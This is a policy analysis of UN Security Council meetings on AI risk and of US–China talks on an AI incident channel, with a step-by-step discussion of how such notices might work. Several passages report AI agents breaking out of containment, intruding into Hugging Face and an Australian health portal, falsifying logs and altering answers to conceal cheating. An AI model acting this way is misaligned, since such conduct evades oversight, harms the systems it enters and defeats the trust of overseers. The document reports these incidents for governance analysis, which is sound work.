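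At the Council's first meeting on AI, Zeng warned of human extinction. China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. In December 2024, Guterres urged the Council to set up international guardrails because AI was outpacing people's ability to govern it, according to The Manila Times' *Humanity's fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024).

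The UN has a long transcript of the 2025 debate, but speech-recognition software produced it and it is not an official record. It gives Bengio's name as "Joshua Vencio", for example. All fifteen Council members mentioned military or security uses of AI. Only South Korea, Slovenia, Russia and the United States referred to a danger to humanity as a whole, and the American speaker did so to dismiss it. Britain's David Lammy said that superintelligence was on the horizon, but the dangers he listed were new chemical and biological weapons, disinformation and escalation by mistake.

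Bengio went much further than the governments. He told the Council that AI might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and he named three risks: that a few companies or countries would gain too much power, that malicious users would exploit AI models, and that people would lose control of them. He said this loss of control might be irreversible and that governments should plan for it even if its probability was small. He also asked for technology to verify agreements, since countries that distrust each other will want to check compliance.

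A year later, loss of control was a main subject of the meeting. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Security Council Report's view that this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Indian Express reported that, while the Council was meeting, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters elsewhere in New York that an OpenAI agent had also got into an Australian government website in June.

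In 2026 Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent". This was a stronger claim than his 2025 warning about a permanent loss of control, which nobody has seen, but it referred to a range of dangers that included behaviour already on record.

The hosts' programmes and invitations therefore changed most. Governments said less about how a lead in frontier AI might unsettle relations between nuclear rivals. Pakistan's defence minister came closest to addressing this problem in 2025, when he said that AI shortens the time for decisions and called on states to communicate about AI and nuclear weapons and to avoid giving one another incentives to strike first. None of the executives' reported proposals in 2026 dealt with that problem.

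### What the briefers proposed in 2026

Bengio spoke first. He described agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. Their confirmation is a good answer to doubts about the incidents. It is weaker support for predictions about much more capable systems, because nobody can confirm those yet.

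He also bluntly criticised the companies whose heads spoke after him, saying that they admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. He did not accept that the race between them left them no choice: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." A single company can slow down, though it may only hand the lead to a less careful one. Bengio's proposals would apply to all of them. He called for licences for frontier AI, according to Stanciuc. He also called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

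Amodei named misuse and loss of control as the two main risks, and said both were grave enough to concern the Council. He promised that his company would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, but said the risks were bigger than any one company, as dpa-AFX (2026) reported. His requests to governments were fairly modest. He wanted "narrow" agreements that every member state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also proposed common standards for testing models, better evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

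Amodei's proposed ban would add little for most states, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop biological weapons by any method. It would add more if it obliged governments to make companies test whether their models can help develop these weapons and block requests for such help. The Council created a similar duty in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The ban therefore suits the Council's powers better than the broader plans put to it in 2026, but it would not make models easier to control.

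Altman argued that governments accountable to their people should shape the most important decisions, which he said "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He wanted common standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities and risks, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other about new vulnerabilities.

He also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Applied strictly, this rule is much more demanding than Amodei's ban. If Bengio is right that the companies have no convincing technical solutions, they cannot meet it for the systems they are trying to build now. The rule's effect also depends heavily on who judges the evidence, because a company that judges its own evidence still decides whether to build.

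Delangue said his company had learned from the July attack how describing AI in human terms and using science-fiction imagery stir up fear, and that "fear-based narratives" lead to poor decisions about a basic technology. In his view, the biggest risk is "asymmetry", in which attackers have better AI than defenders, or a few companies or countries have better AI than everyone else. He recommended open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, to reduce this asymmetry.

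Delangue could argue from his own experience that limits meant to stop attackers had hindered a victim. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model in its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions. But the argument works better for cyberattacks than for the danger Amodei described. A company can repair its software within hours of learning about a flaw, whereas a population cannot be vaccinated against a new pathogen that fast, and the person making the pathogen could also use an open model. Delangue also has a commercial interest in open models, since hosting them is his company's business.

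Choi, Bengio and Altman share Delangue's concern about concentrated power but differ from Delangue over the remedy. Mishra, in *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, reports that Choi told the Council in 2025 that progress was too concentrated in a handful of companies and countries. Bengio listed concentration of power among his three threats in both years, and Altman said that AI might "concentrate power in too few hands". Licences would let governments control the few companies at the frontier but might make it harder for others to join them. Open models would make it easier for others to join, but governments would lose some control.

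All four briefers wanted better disclosure or reporting of AI incidents, which governments can support whatever they think of superintelligence.

### How governments answered

The United States had set out its position a year earlier, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Klare quotes him. (The machine-made transcript has "in" instead of "and", which would make the objection much narrower.) Kratsios also listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that he considered obstacles to progress. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, noted the contrast with what the United States had promoted when it hosted the 2024 meeting under the previous administration.

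On 22 September 2026, the day before the Council met, Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He said the United States would encourage the technology and watch it closely through the Department of Justice, according to Arab News. The next day, Kratsios told the Council that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He added, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", and urged governments to build their own expertise.

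That last argument is reasonable, but it also supports studying AI together. The UN's scientific panel does that, yet the United States had voted against appointing its members. A government can object to UN regulation and still want UN research, and the American position would be easier to defend if it had separated the two.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cooperation across borders. The remarks that news agencies reported don't commit China to any particular limit on its own companies, though they sound like the opposite of the American position. China also wants fewer technological barriers in return. In a 2025 speech, its vice foreign minister had called the Council's role in AI governance and in managing new kinds of security risk indispensable, but he also attacked those barriers and the "overstretching" of national security,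 presumably referring to American export controls on advanced chips.

France went furthest among the permanent members. Barrot said that AI capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and urged states to write common rules within the UN. Applied strictly, his principle would slow the leading companies, which Kratsios refused to do. His position was also a change for France, which had given extreme risks little attention at its Paris summit in February 2025. At the Council that September, the French speaker had talked mainly about peacekeeping, disinformation and weapons.

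Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not rely on technology companies to protect the public. He wanted companies to be more transparent and governments to be better prepared to prevent AI accidents. Britain will put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 has no formal veto, but it works by consensus and includes the United States, China and Russia, so Britain should expect the same objections there.

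Russia objects to the forum for discussing AI at least as much as to the forecasts of its risks. It wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. Its deputy ambassador said any international dialogue should work by consensus, include everyone and take place between governments. A Russian speaker had warned in 2025 that an AI race could, like an arms race, pose an "existential risk to humanity's future".

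### Why no resolution followed

A binding measure on frontier AI would need the consent of the United States, and American officials rejected any such measure in both 2025 and 2026. The prospect of a veto can discourage proposals, because governments seldom spend months drafting a text they expect to fail. The Council can instead issue a presidential statement, which is weaker but requires all fifteen members to agree.

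Such statements are hard to negotiate even on familiar subjects. On 11 September 2026 the Council was due to adopt its first statement on terrorism in five years, at a meeting where briefers were to discuss militants' use of AI and drones. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that talks over the wording on new technology had been tense. The Council has had counter-terrorism machinery since 2001 but has nothing similar for AI.

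Members also disagree about whether AI is the Council's business. According to Security Council Report, some think the Council must follow technology closely to prevent threats to peace, while others prefer the General Assembly and specialised forums. Russia told the Council in 2025 that it could not see how such a general subject fitted the mandate to maintain international peace and security. After the 2026 meeting, Russia's mission argued again that Western states are over-represented on the Council and might impose a self-serving approach on everyone else, according to the Russian news agency RAPSI.

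The complaint about representation has some merit, since most states have no seat on the Council. But Russia can veto any resolution, so the Council cannot impose one on it. The argument about the mandate is weaker. In 2014 the Council unanimously declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although no government or armed group had caused it. If an epidemic qualifies, an AI system that escapes control and attacks other countries' networks could qualify too.

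Such a declaration lets the Council impose binding measures. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026), published shortly before the September meeting, finds that members have done little to work out when AI would meet the test. The Council is used to dealing with identifiable culprits, but with AI it is often unclear who is responsible. No government ordered the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, and the company that ran the agents had not meant them to attack anyone.

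The Council also has no technical body to consult on AI. When it dealt with the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, it could draw on reports from International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. The UN's scientific panel does not report to the Council, and Bengio addressed it because France had invited him. Nobody is responsible for telling ambassadors that a model has become dangerous, or that a rival's claim to have such a model is false.

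According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, creating a new AI body under the Council would require more agreement among the permanent members than now exists. The center recommends adapting the Council's existing arrangements, for example through regular briefings on AI. Slovenia asked the secretary-general for such briefings in 2025. The center expects less resistance to using AI in the Council's own work, such as peacekeeping and monitoring sanctions. Members held an informal meeting on such uses on 2 September 2026.

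American opposition was the decisive obstacle in 2026. Even with an agreed mandate and a staff of inspectors, the Council would not have adopted a binding text as long as the United States meant to block it. If a later administration dropped that opposition, the lack of technical advice would quickly become the main problem, because the Council would not know what to require or whether anyone was complying.

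### Company heads before a security body

Three of the four briefers in 2026 ran companies that profit from AI, so it is reasonable to worry that they told the Council which dangers to fear and which remedies to consider. Large companies can afford elaborate tests and licences more easily than small ones, so even sincere proposals for strict standards may protect their position. Dramatic warnings also advertise the product's power. Governments have few independent sources, so an executive can omit awkward facts with little risk that an ambassador will notice.

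The argument for hearing from people at AI companies is that they know things governments do not. OpenAI had run the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had observed the attack as its target. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached external systems during tests. An independent expert could have described these events only after the companies disclosed them.

The companies also showed little sign of a common position at the meeting. Delangue told the Council that talk like Amodei's could mislead the public, and Bengio accused the companies of choosing to race. Company influence was not new. Clark had spoken for Anthropic in 2023, when he too told governments not to leave AI development to the private sector, and LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he spoke in 2024. Only the 2025 meeting relied on academics and the secretary-general, and most governments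 there discussed subjects other than the danger Bengio had described.

The companies' knowledge is a good reason to question them, but not to let them choose the subject or propose remedies unopposed. A briefing is a poor way to question anyone, because executives read out prepared statements and ambassadors mostly do the same. The Council would learn more if people who had independently examined the models or the incidents spoke at the same meeting, and if governments could send the companies written questions beforehand. The presidency could arrange both without a resolution, because it already decides whom to propose as briefers.

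### What a debate can achieve without a text

Promises made in a Council debate go on record. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required, and Altman told it that companies need strong evidence before they build. Neither promise is enforceable, but regulators, legislators and journalists can quote them if Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model despite doubts raised by its own tests.

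Debates may also slowly affect international law. The NYU paper argues that by repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control", states help to form customary law, which develops from what states do and what they believe the law requires. This is plausible for weapons, since many governments say the law requires human control over the use of force. It is less plausible for loss of control over a company's model, because governments have expressed concern about this but hardly any has claimed that existing law obliges it to prevent such a loss. A state that consistently objects while a custom is forming can also avoid being bound by it, so the American statements of 2025 and 2026 may have legal as well as political uses.

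The most immediate benefit is probably information. The Council's ten elected members include countries with no frontier AI company and few specialists, and their diplomats heard directly from people involved in a serious incident. They also heard the United States and China state their positions the day before Trump received Xi in Washington. But no one present could inspect a data centre or find out whether either country's most capable models were safer than its rival feared.

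## Talks between the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

In bilateral talks, the United States and China can discuss an AI model's escape, its military use and its effect on the nuclear balance in one meeting. They began talking about the dangers of AI in November 2023 and took almost three years to agree on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. As of the end of November 2026, neither government appears to have said publicly what counts as an incident.

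### From Woodside to Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI at Woodside, south of San Francisco. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI, and the leaders authorised their officials to continue the discussions. The officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese side treated the fear of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to American export controls. This account may be one-sided, since the participant quoted by name, Daniel Remler, led AI policy at the US State Department.

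In Lima that November, the leaders still agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says he then urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

They had ignored the subject for a year but changed their policy in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, showed what it could do, and held it back from general release. People in government and industry saw the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel.

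Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. Bessent announced there that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and said the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). The following week, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026).

Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first session in New York on 20 September. It was a small part of a round of trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers it in one sentence. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry placed it under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Bessent and He Lifeng meet often and have their leaders' confidence, which is useful for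 a new channel. But neither is in charge of armed forces or a laboratory that tests models, and a tariff dispute could easily interrupt their talks on AI.

### The summits in Washington and Shenzhen

Before Xi reached Washington later that week, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. Xi said at the White House that people must always keep AI under control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two countries' public roles had nearly reversed since Geneva two years earlier, when the Americans raised the danger of runaway AI and the Chinese played it down.

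The White House then announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define what counts as an incident. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks even this limited result may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

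Bessent set out what he expected from November in a speech in New York on the 10th, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is the official aim closest to crisis stability.

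Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but he gave two versions of the agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a person. Under the second version, software could choose targets by itself once a general had approved the campaign. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike, and notes that the American government has not explained how much involvement it considers enough.

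The Chinese account is more general still. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it mentions no limit on military systems. The agreement Bessent described may still exist, since leaders say things in private that neither side writes down. But an unwritten understanding that only one party has described commits the other party to little.

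It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The leaders' meeting does not seem to have counted as a round. In a commentary published by the Chinese outlet Caixin five days after that meeting, Gilad Abiri treated the dialogue as still to come and asked that it cover what developers must do before they release a system. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave the date as November 27, but no other report seems to confirm it. Neither government appears to have published an account of a session by the end of the month. The next obvious occasion for talks is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

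### When a company's agent crosses a border

Incidents of the kind the channel is meant for have already happened, though not yet between the United States and China. VOA reports that nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide their actions. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. An OpenAI agent also entered an Australian government health data portal connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

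Neither case caused an international crisis. Hugging Face is a private company based in the United States, and Australia is an American ally with little reason to suspect an American attack. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche considered what would happen if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he found it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

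If an American company's AI agent entered the control network of a Chinese electricity supplier during a test, Chinese investigators would see an intruder that worked from American servers, ran on an American model and deleted its traces, as a spy would. The company's private ownership would prove little, because it might also sell its models to the US government. An American denial would also prove little, because the Americans would deny involvement if they were guilty. They might not learn the truth for a week, as happened to OpenAI in July.

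The Chinese government might only protest and repair its network if the intrusion happened when relations were calm, but it might take the same intrusion as preparation for war during a confrontation over Taiwan. A government that expected rivals to sabotage its AI projects, as they would under MAIM, would be even quicker to mistake a stray AI agent's intrusion for an attack.

A guilty government could also exploit the confusion by breaking into a network and blaming a runaway agent. Chinese investigators would know this, so an American explanation would have to include evidence they could check.

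### An incident notice, step by step

The American government could warn Beijing about the agent in the electricity network only if the company reported it first. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a requirement, a company has reasons to wait, since an early report may bring lawsuits and may turn out to be wrong. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested that his state could act before Washington does. He was speaking to Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, whose article Wallstreetcn carried as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A California rule could require many of the leading companies to report, but only the federal government can pass the warning to Beijing.

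American officials would next decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. Triolo thinks a likely trigger for a report is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The electricity case would immediately meet that test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, the Americans could choose not to report the electricity case as long as the power stayed on.

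Triolo's trigger is better for crisis stability. An intruder who sits in a power network without doing damage would look to a government like preparation for an attack, so failing to give notice is most dangerous at that point. The drawback is that officials would receive many trivial warnings, because agents stray onto websites far more often than they threaten a power grid. After fifty of these, officials may not read the next one carefully. The governments could avoid this by listing critical networks, such as power, hospitals and military command, and requiring a notice for any intrusion into those. But each side might hesitate to tell the other which networks it considers most important.

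Triolo suggests that technical staff send the notice, working either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Unlike Bessent, they could say whether the company had stopped the agent, but they might need permission from several superiors before telling a rival anything. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The channel therefore probably needs two levels, with technical staff handling most cases and a fast route to the leaders for the worst.

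The first message could be short. The Chinese would benefit most from knowing when the agent escaped, whether it was still active and which internet addresses it was using, so that they could block it. An explanation of how it got in could follow later. That is harder to share because it shows what the model can do and may describe a software flaw that American intelligence agencies also exploit. The company would also worry about its trade secrets.

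China would have secrets to protect in its reply. Washington would learn from a bare acknowledgement that its message had arrived, but not whether Beijing believed it. If Chinese engineers confirmed seeing the agent and asked about a second address, the Americans would be much more reassured, but they would also learn how closely China watches that network and where its defences had failed. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such sensitive information.

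The first message might also come from the victim's side. Hugging Face reported the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it, so after a similar attack on a Chinese target, Beijing would ask Washington whether the intruder was American. Washington might truthfully answer "We do not know yet" for several days, which would sound evasive. The governments could agree in advance on how long that answer is acceptable and what the other side should do in the meantime.

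A notice can change what a government believes even if some notices are lies. Suppose half of such intrusions are accidents and half are deliberate attacks. The sender reports every accident and falsely claims an accident in a fifth of its attacks. A government that receives a notice should then put the chance that the intrusion was an attack at about 17%, down from 50%.

If companies detect and report only 40% of accidents in time, a notice still helps, but it lowers the chance of an attack only to 33%. When no notice arrives, an attack is certain if the sender reports every accident, but the chance is only 57% if the sender misses most of them. A very reliable channel therefore creates a danger, because the rare accident that nobody notices will look deliberate. Each government would need to know how often the other's companies miss accidents, which is a good reason to exchange testing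 methods as well as warnings.

Chinese negotiators seem to have thought about some of this. Yuyuan Tantian, which had spoken to someone involved on the Chinese side, wrote that the governments need to settle which events to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if one of them fails to report. The last point will be the hardest, since neither government answers to a higher authority, and one that suspects the other of breaking its promise can do little except complain or stop reporting its own incidents.

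### Older arrangements between rivals

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have likened the AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 actually carried typed messages. It was meant to prevent delays like those of the Cuban missile crisis a year earlier, when letters between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive.

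The best-known early use of the Washington–Moscow hotline resembles an AI incident notice. In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American planes heading for the area were going to the ship's aid. He knew their purpose because his own forces had sent them. If an American company loses track of an AI agent, the president may be able to reach Beijing immediately but have no reliable information to share.

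In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A channel for AI incidents needs something close to this, because the agreement covers events that no government ordered. But AI agents are harder for governments to track, because companies own them and can start a thousand in an afternoon, whereas the two governments owned all their nuclear weapons and knew roughly where they were.

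The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea between the United States and the Soviet Union required warships to keep clear of one another, signal their manoeuvres and refrain from simulated attacks on the other side's vessels. Naval officers from the two countries met every year to review incidents. These officers commanded the ships and did not want collisions, which helped the agreement survive bad years in relations between the two governments.

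An equivalent for AI would require companies to keep agents under test away from the other country's hospitals, power grids and command networks, and engineers from both countries to review the year's incidents together. The channel announced in September 2026 only handles warnings after something has gone wrong. Rules of conduct would also be harder to apply to AI, because an agent doesn't display its nationality as a warship does. Developers could make their agents identify themselves to any system they enter, but an agent that falsifies logs might also stop identifying itself.

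Chinese and American officers held their annual maritime talks in Shanghai in 2026 and discussed safety at sea and in the air, according to Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). So the two militaries can keep technical talks going despite the rivalry. But when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. A hotline for AI would fail in the same way if one government refused to answer in order to show displeasure.

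### Why each side distrusts the other

Chinese officials suspect that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that they see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Their demand in Geneva to discuss export controls fits this suspicion, since the United States was already restricting China's access to chips. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage, and predicted tighter controls on Chinese AI.

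The prediction about controls came true on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, when the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent therefore runs both the department that helped write the restriction and the American side of the AI dialogue. He may see no conflict, because he thinks an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder which role he puts first.

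American distrust concerns China's conduct outside the talks. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, though it did not say that Beijing had endorsed the campaigns. The office said that such copying also strips out safety protections. If so, the copying is both a commercial grievance and a safety problem that the two countries might discuss.

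Some Americans also fear that China will again win concessions by pleading that it is behind. The Los Angeles Times cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's cybersecurity negotiations as earlier agreements that Washington came to think had hurt American companies. This concern has some force against a deal to limit how fast each side may advance, but much less against an agreement to give notice of incidents, which would burden a lagging country about as much as a leading one. Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said before the May summit that American policymakers offered almost no support for formal talks with China on governing AI because they saw a winner-take-all race.

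### Does Beijing take extreme risk less seriously?

The Geneva meeting is the best-known evidence that it does. Sullivan says that Chinese leaders are less preoccupied with AGI than Americans are, and that they found talk of losing control abstract because it had little to do with how they saw AI spreading through their economy. China's lack of a state project to build AGI and the modest size of its AI companies are consistent with this. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, points out that leading Chinese AI companies that had gone public were worth about $20 billion when OpenAI was worth about $800 billion.

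Remler, however, thinks a lack of money and chips explains China's neglect of AGI better than indifference does. He told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that heads of leading laboratories had complained of having too little computing power. People who despair of catching up evidently think the race matters. But this evidence concerns engineers, and the officials who went to Geneva may have seen things differently.

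Neither explanation shows how Chinese leaders judge the danger of losing control. Xi pressed for an emergency line at Woodside, before most of the alarming incidents, and called for human control of AI in both September and November 2026, but leaders can make such statements without committing to anything. The proposed agenda for the November dialogue is better evidence of their view, because Yuyuan Tantian wanted the two governments to agree on which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control and said both would need to know immediately if a model escaped. In 2024 Chinese officials had reportedly treated the same subject as academic.

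The change may reflect the events of 2026 more than a change of philosophy. After July, officials could worry about agents breaking into other people's computers without believing in superintelligence. The Chinese delegation in Geneva may also have taken the danger seriously and dismissed it only to improve its bargaining position. The difference matters little for an incident channel, because Chinese companies also build agents, which can escape whether or not the companies are aiming at AGI.

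### Terms with two meanings

According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump likes the new term. The Straits Times reports that China's foreign ministry kept "artificial intelligence" in its own account and called the arrangement the "China-US AI Dialogue".

The White House's use of "SI" could cause trouble if officials write the term into the rules. Elsewhere, it refers to a far more capable kind of AI that nobody has built. An "SI incident" could therefore mean any serious accident with AI, as the White House intends, or only one involving that more capable kind. A government that wanted to avoid sending an embarrassing notice could choose the second reading. The term also makes it hard to tell whether Trump and Xi have ever discussed the extreme risks normally associated with it.

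"Strategic stability" is just as ambiguous. After the May summit, both governments said they wanted a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their statements and found that they meant different things, with Washington presenting a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine. Chinese experts quoted by Global Times in November connected the phrase to trade and Taiwan, neither of which is what arms controllers mean by it. Its use in a joint announcement is therefore not evidence that the two leaders discussed how AI might give either side an incentive to strike first.

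### Why two governments moved first, and what others lose

Frontier risk came up first at a multilateral meeting, where China and the United States both endorsed the Bletchley declaration two weeks before Biden met Xi at Woodside. The bilateral talks added a practical arrangement, or at least an agreement to build one. It helped that these talks were private and had no mandate.

American policy also favoured a small forum. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios welcomed diplomacy on superintelligence but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A hotline between two capitals does not create an international body or bind any company. Chan thinks that Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was sure the United States was ahead, which suggests that a Chinese breakthrough might make him less willing to continue just when the two sides most needed to talk.

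China says it wants more than a two-party arrangement. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson, asked whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI globally, replied that the UN should be the main channel. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to be heard. This position appeals to the many governments without frontier companies, and China gives up little by holding it while the United States blocks a broader arrangement.

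Governments outside the channel announced in September miss out on early warnings, because it connects only Washington and Beijing. When an American AI agent entered an Australian government portal, the affected country was outside that channel. An ally like Australia can expect a telephone call anyway. India and Pakistan, however, have nuclear weapons and no comparable AI arrangement with either power, and an unexplained intrusion into one of their command networks during a crisis could be as dangerous as one in China. Excluded states also have no say in what counts as an incident. If the two powers choose a high threshold, such as major economic damage to one of them, it may later become the international standard.

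They can also talk in other forums. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, which includes Australia, met in Shenzhen the same week and discussed safe deployment and responsible use of AI, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. But a government cannot learn from a general discussion whose agent is in its network.

A wider warning system would have a precedent in nuclear safety. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, Sweden detected the radiation before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. Within five months governments had negotiated a convention that obliges a state to notify other countries that an accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar rule for AI would oblige a state to notify any country that an agent had entered. It would need a body to pass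 on the messages, and the present American administration would probably call that global governance. In the meantime, the United States and China could take the simpler step of publishing their definition of an incident and the form of their notices, so that Australia or India could offer each of them the same exchange.
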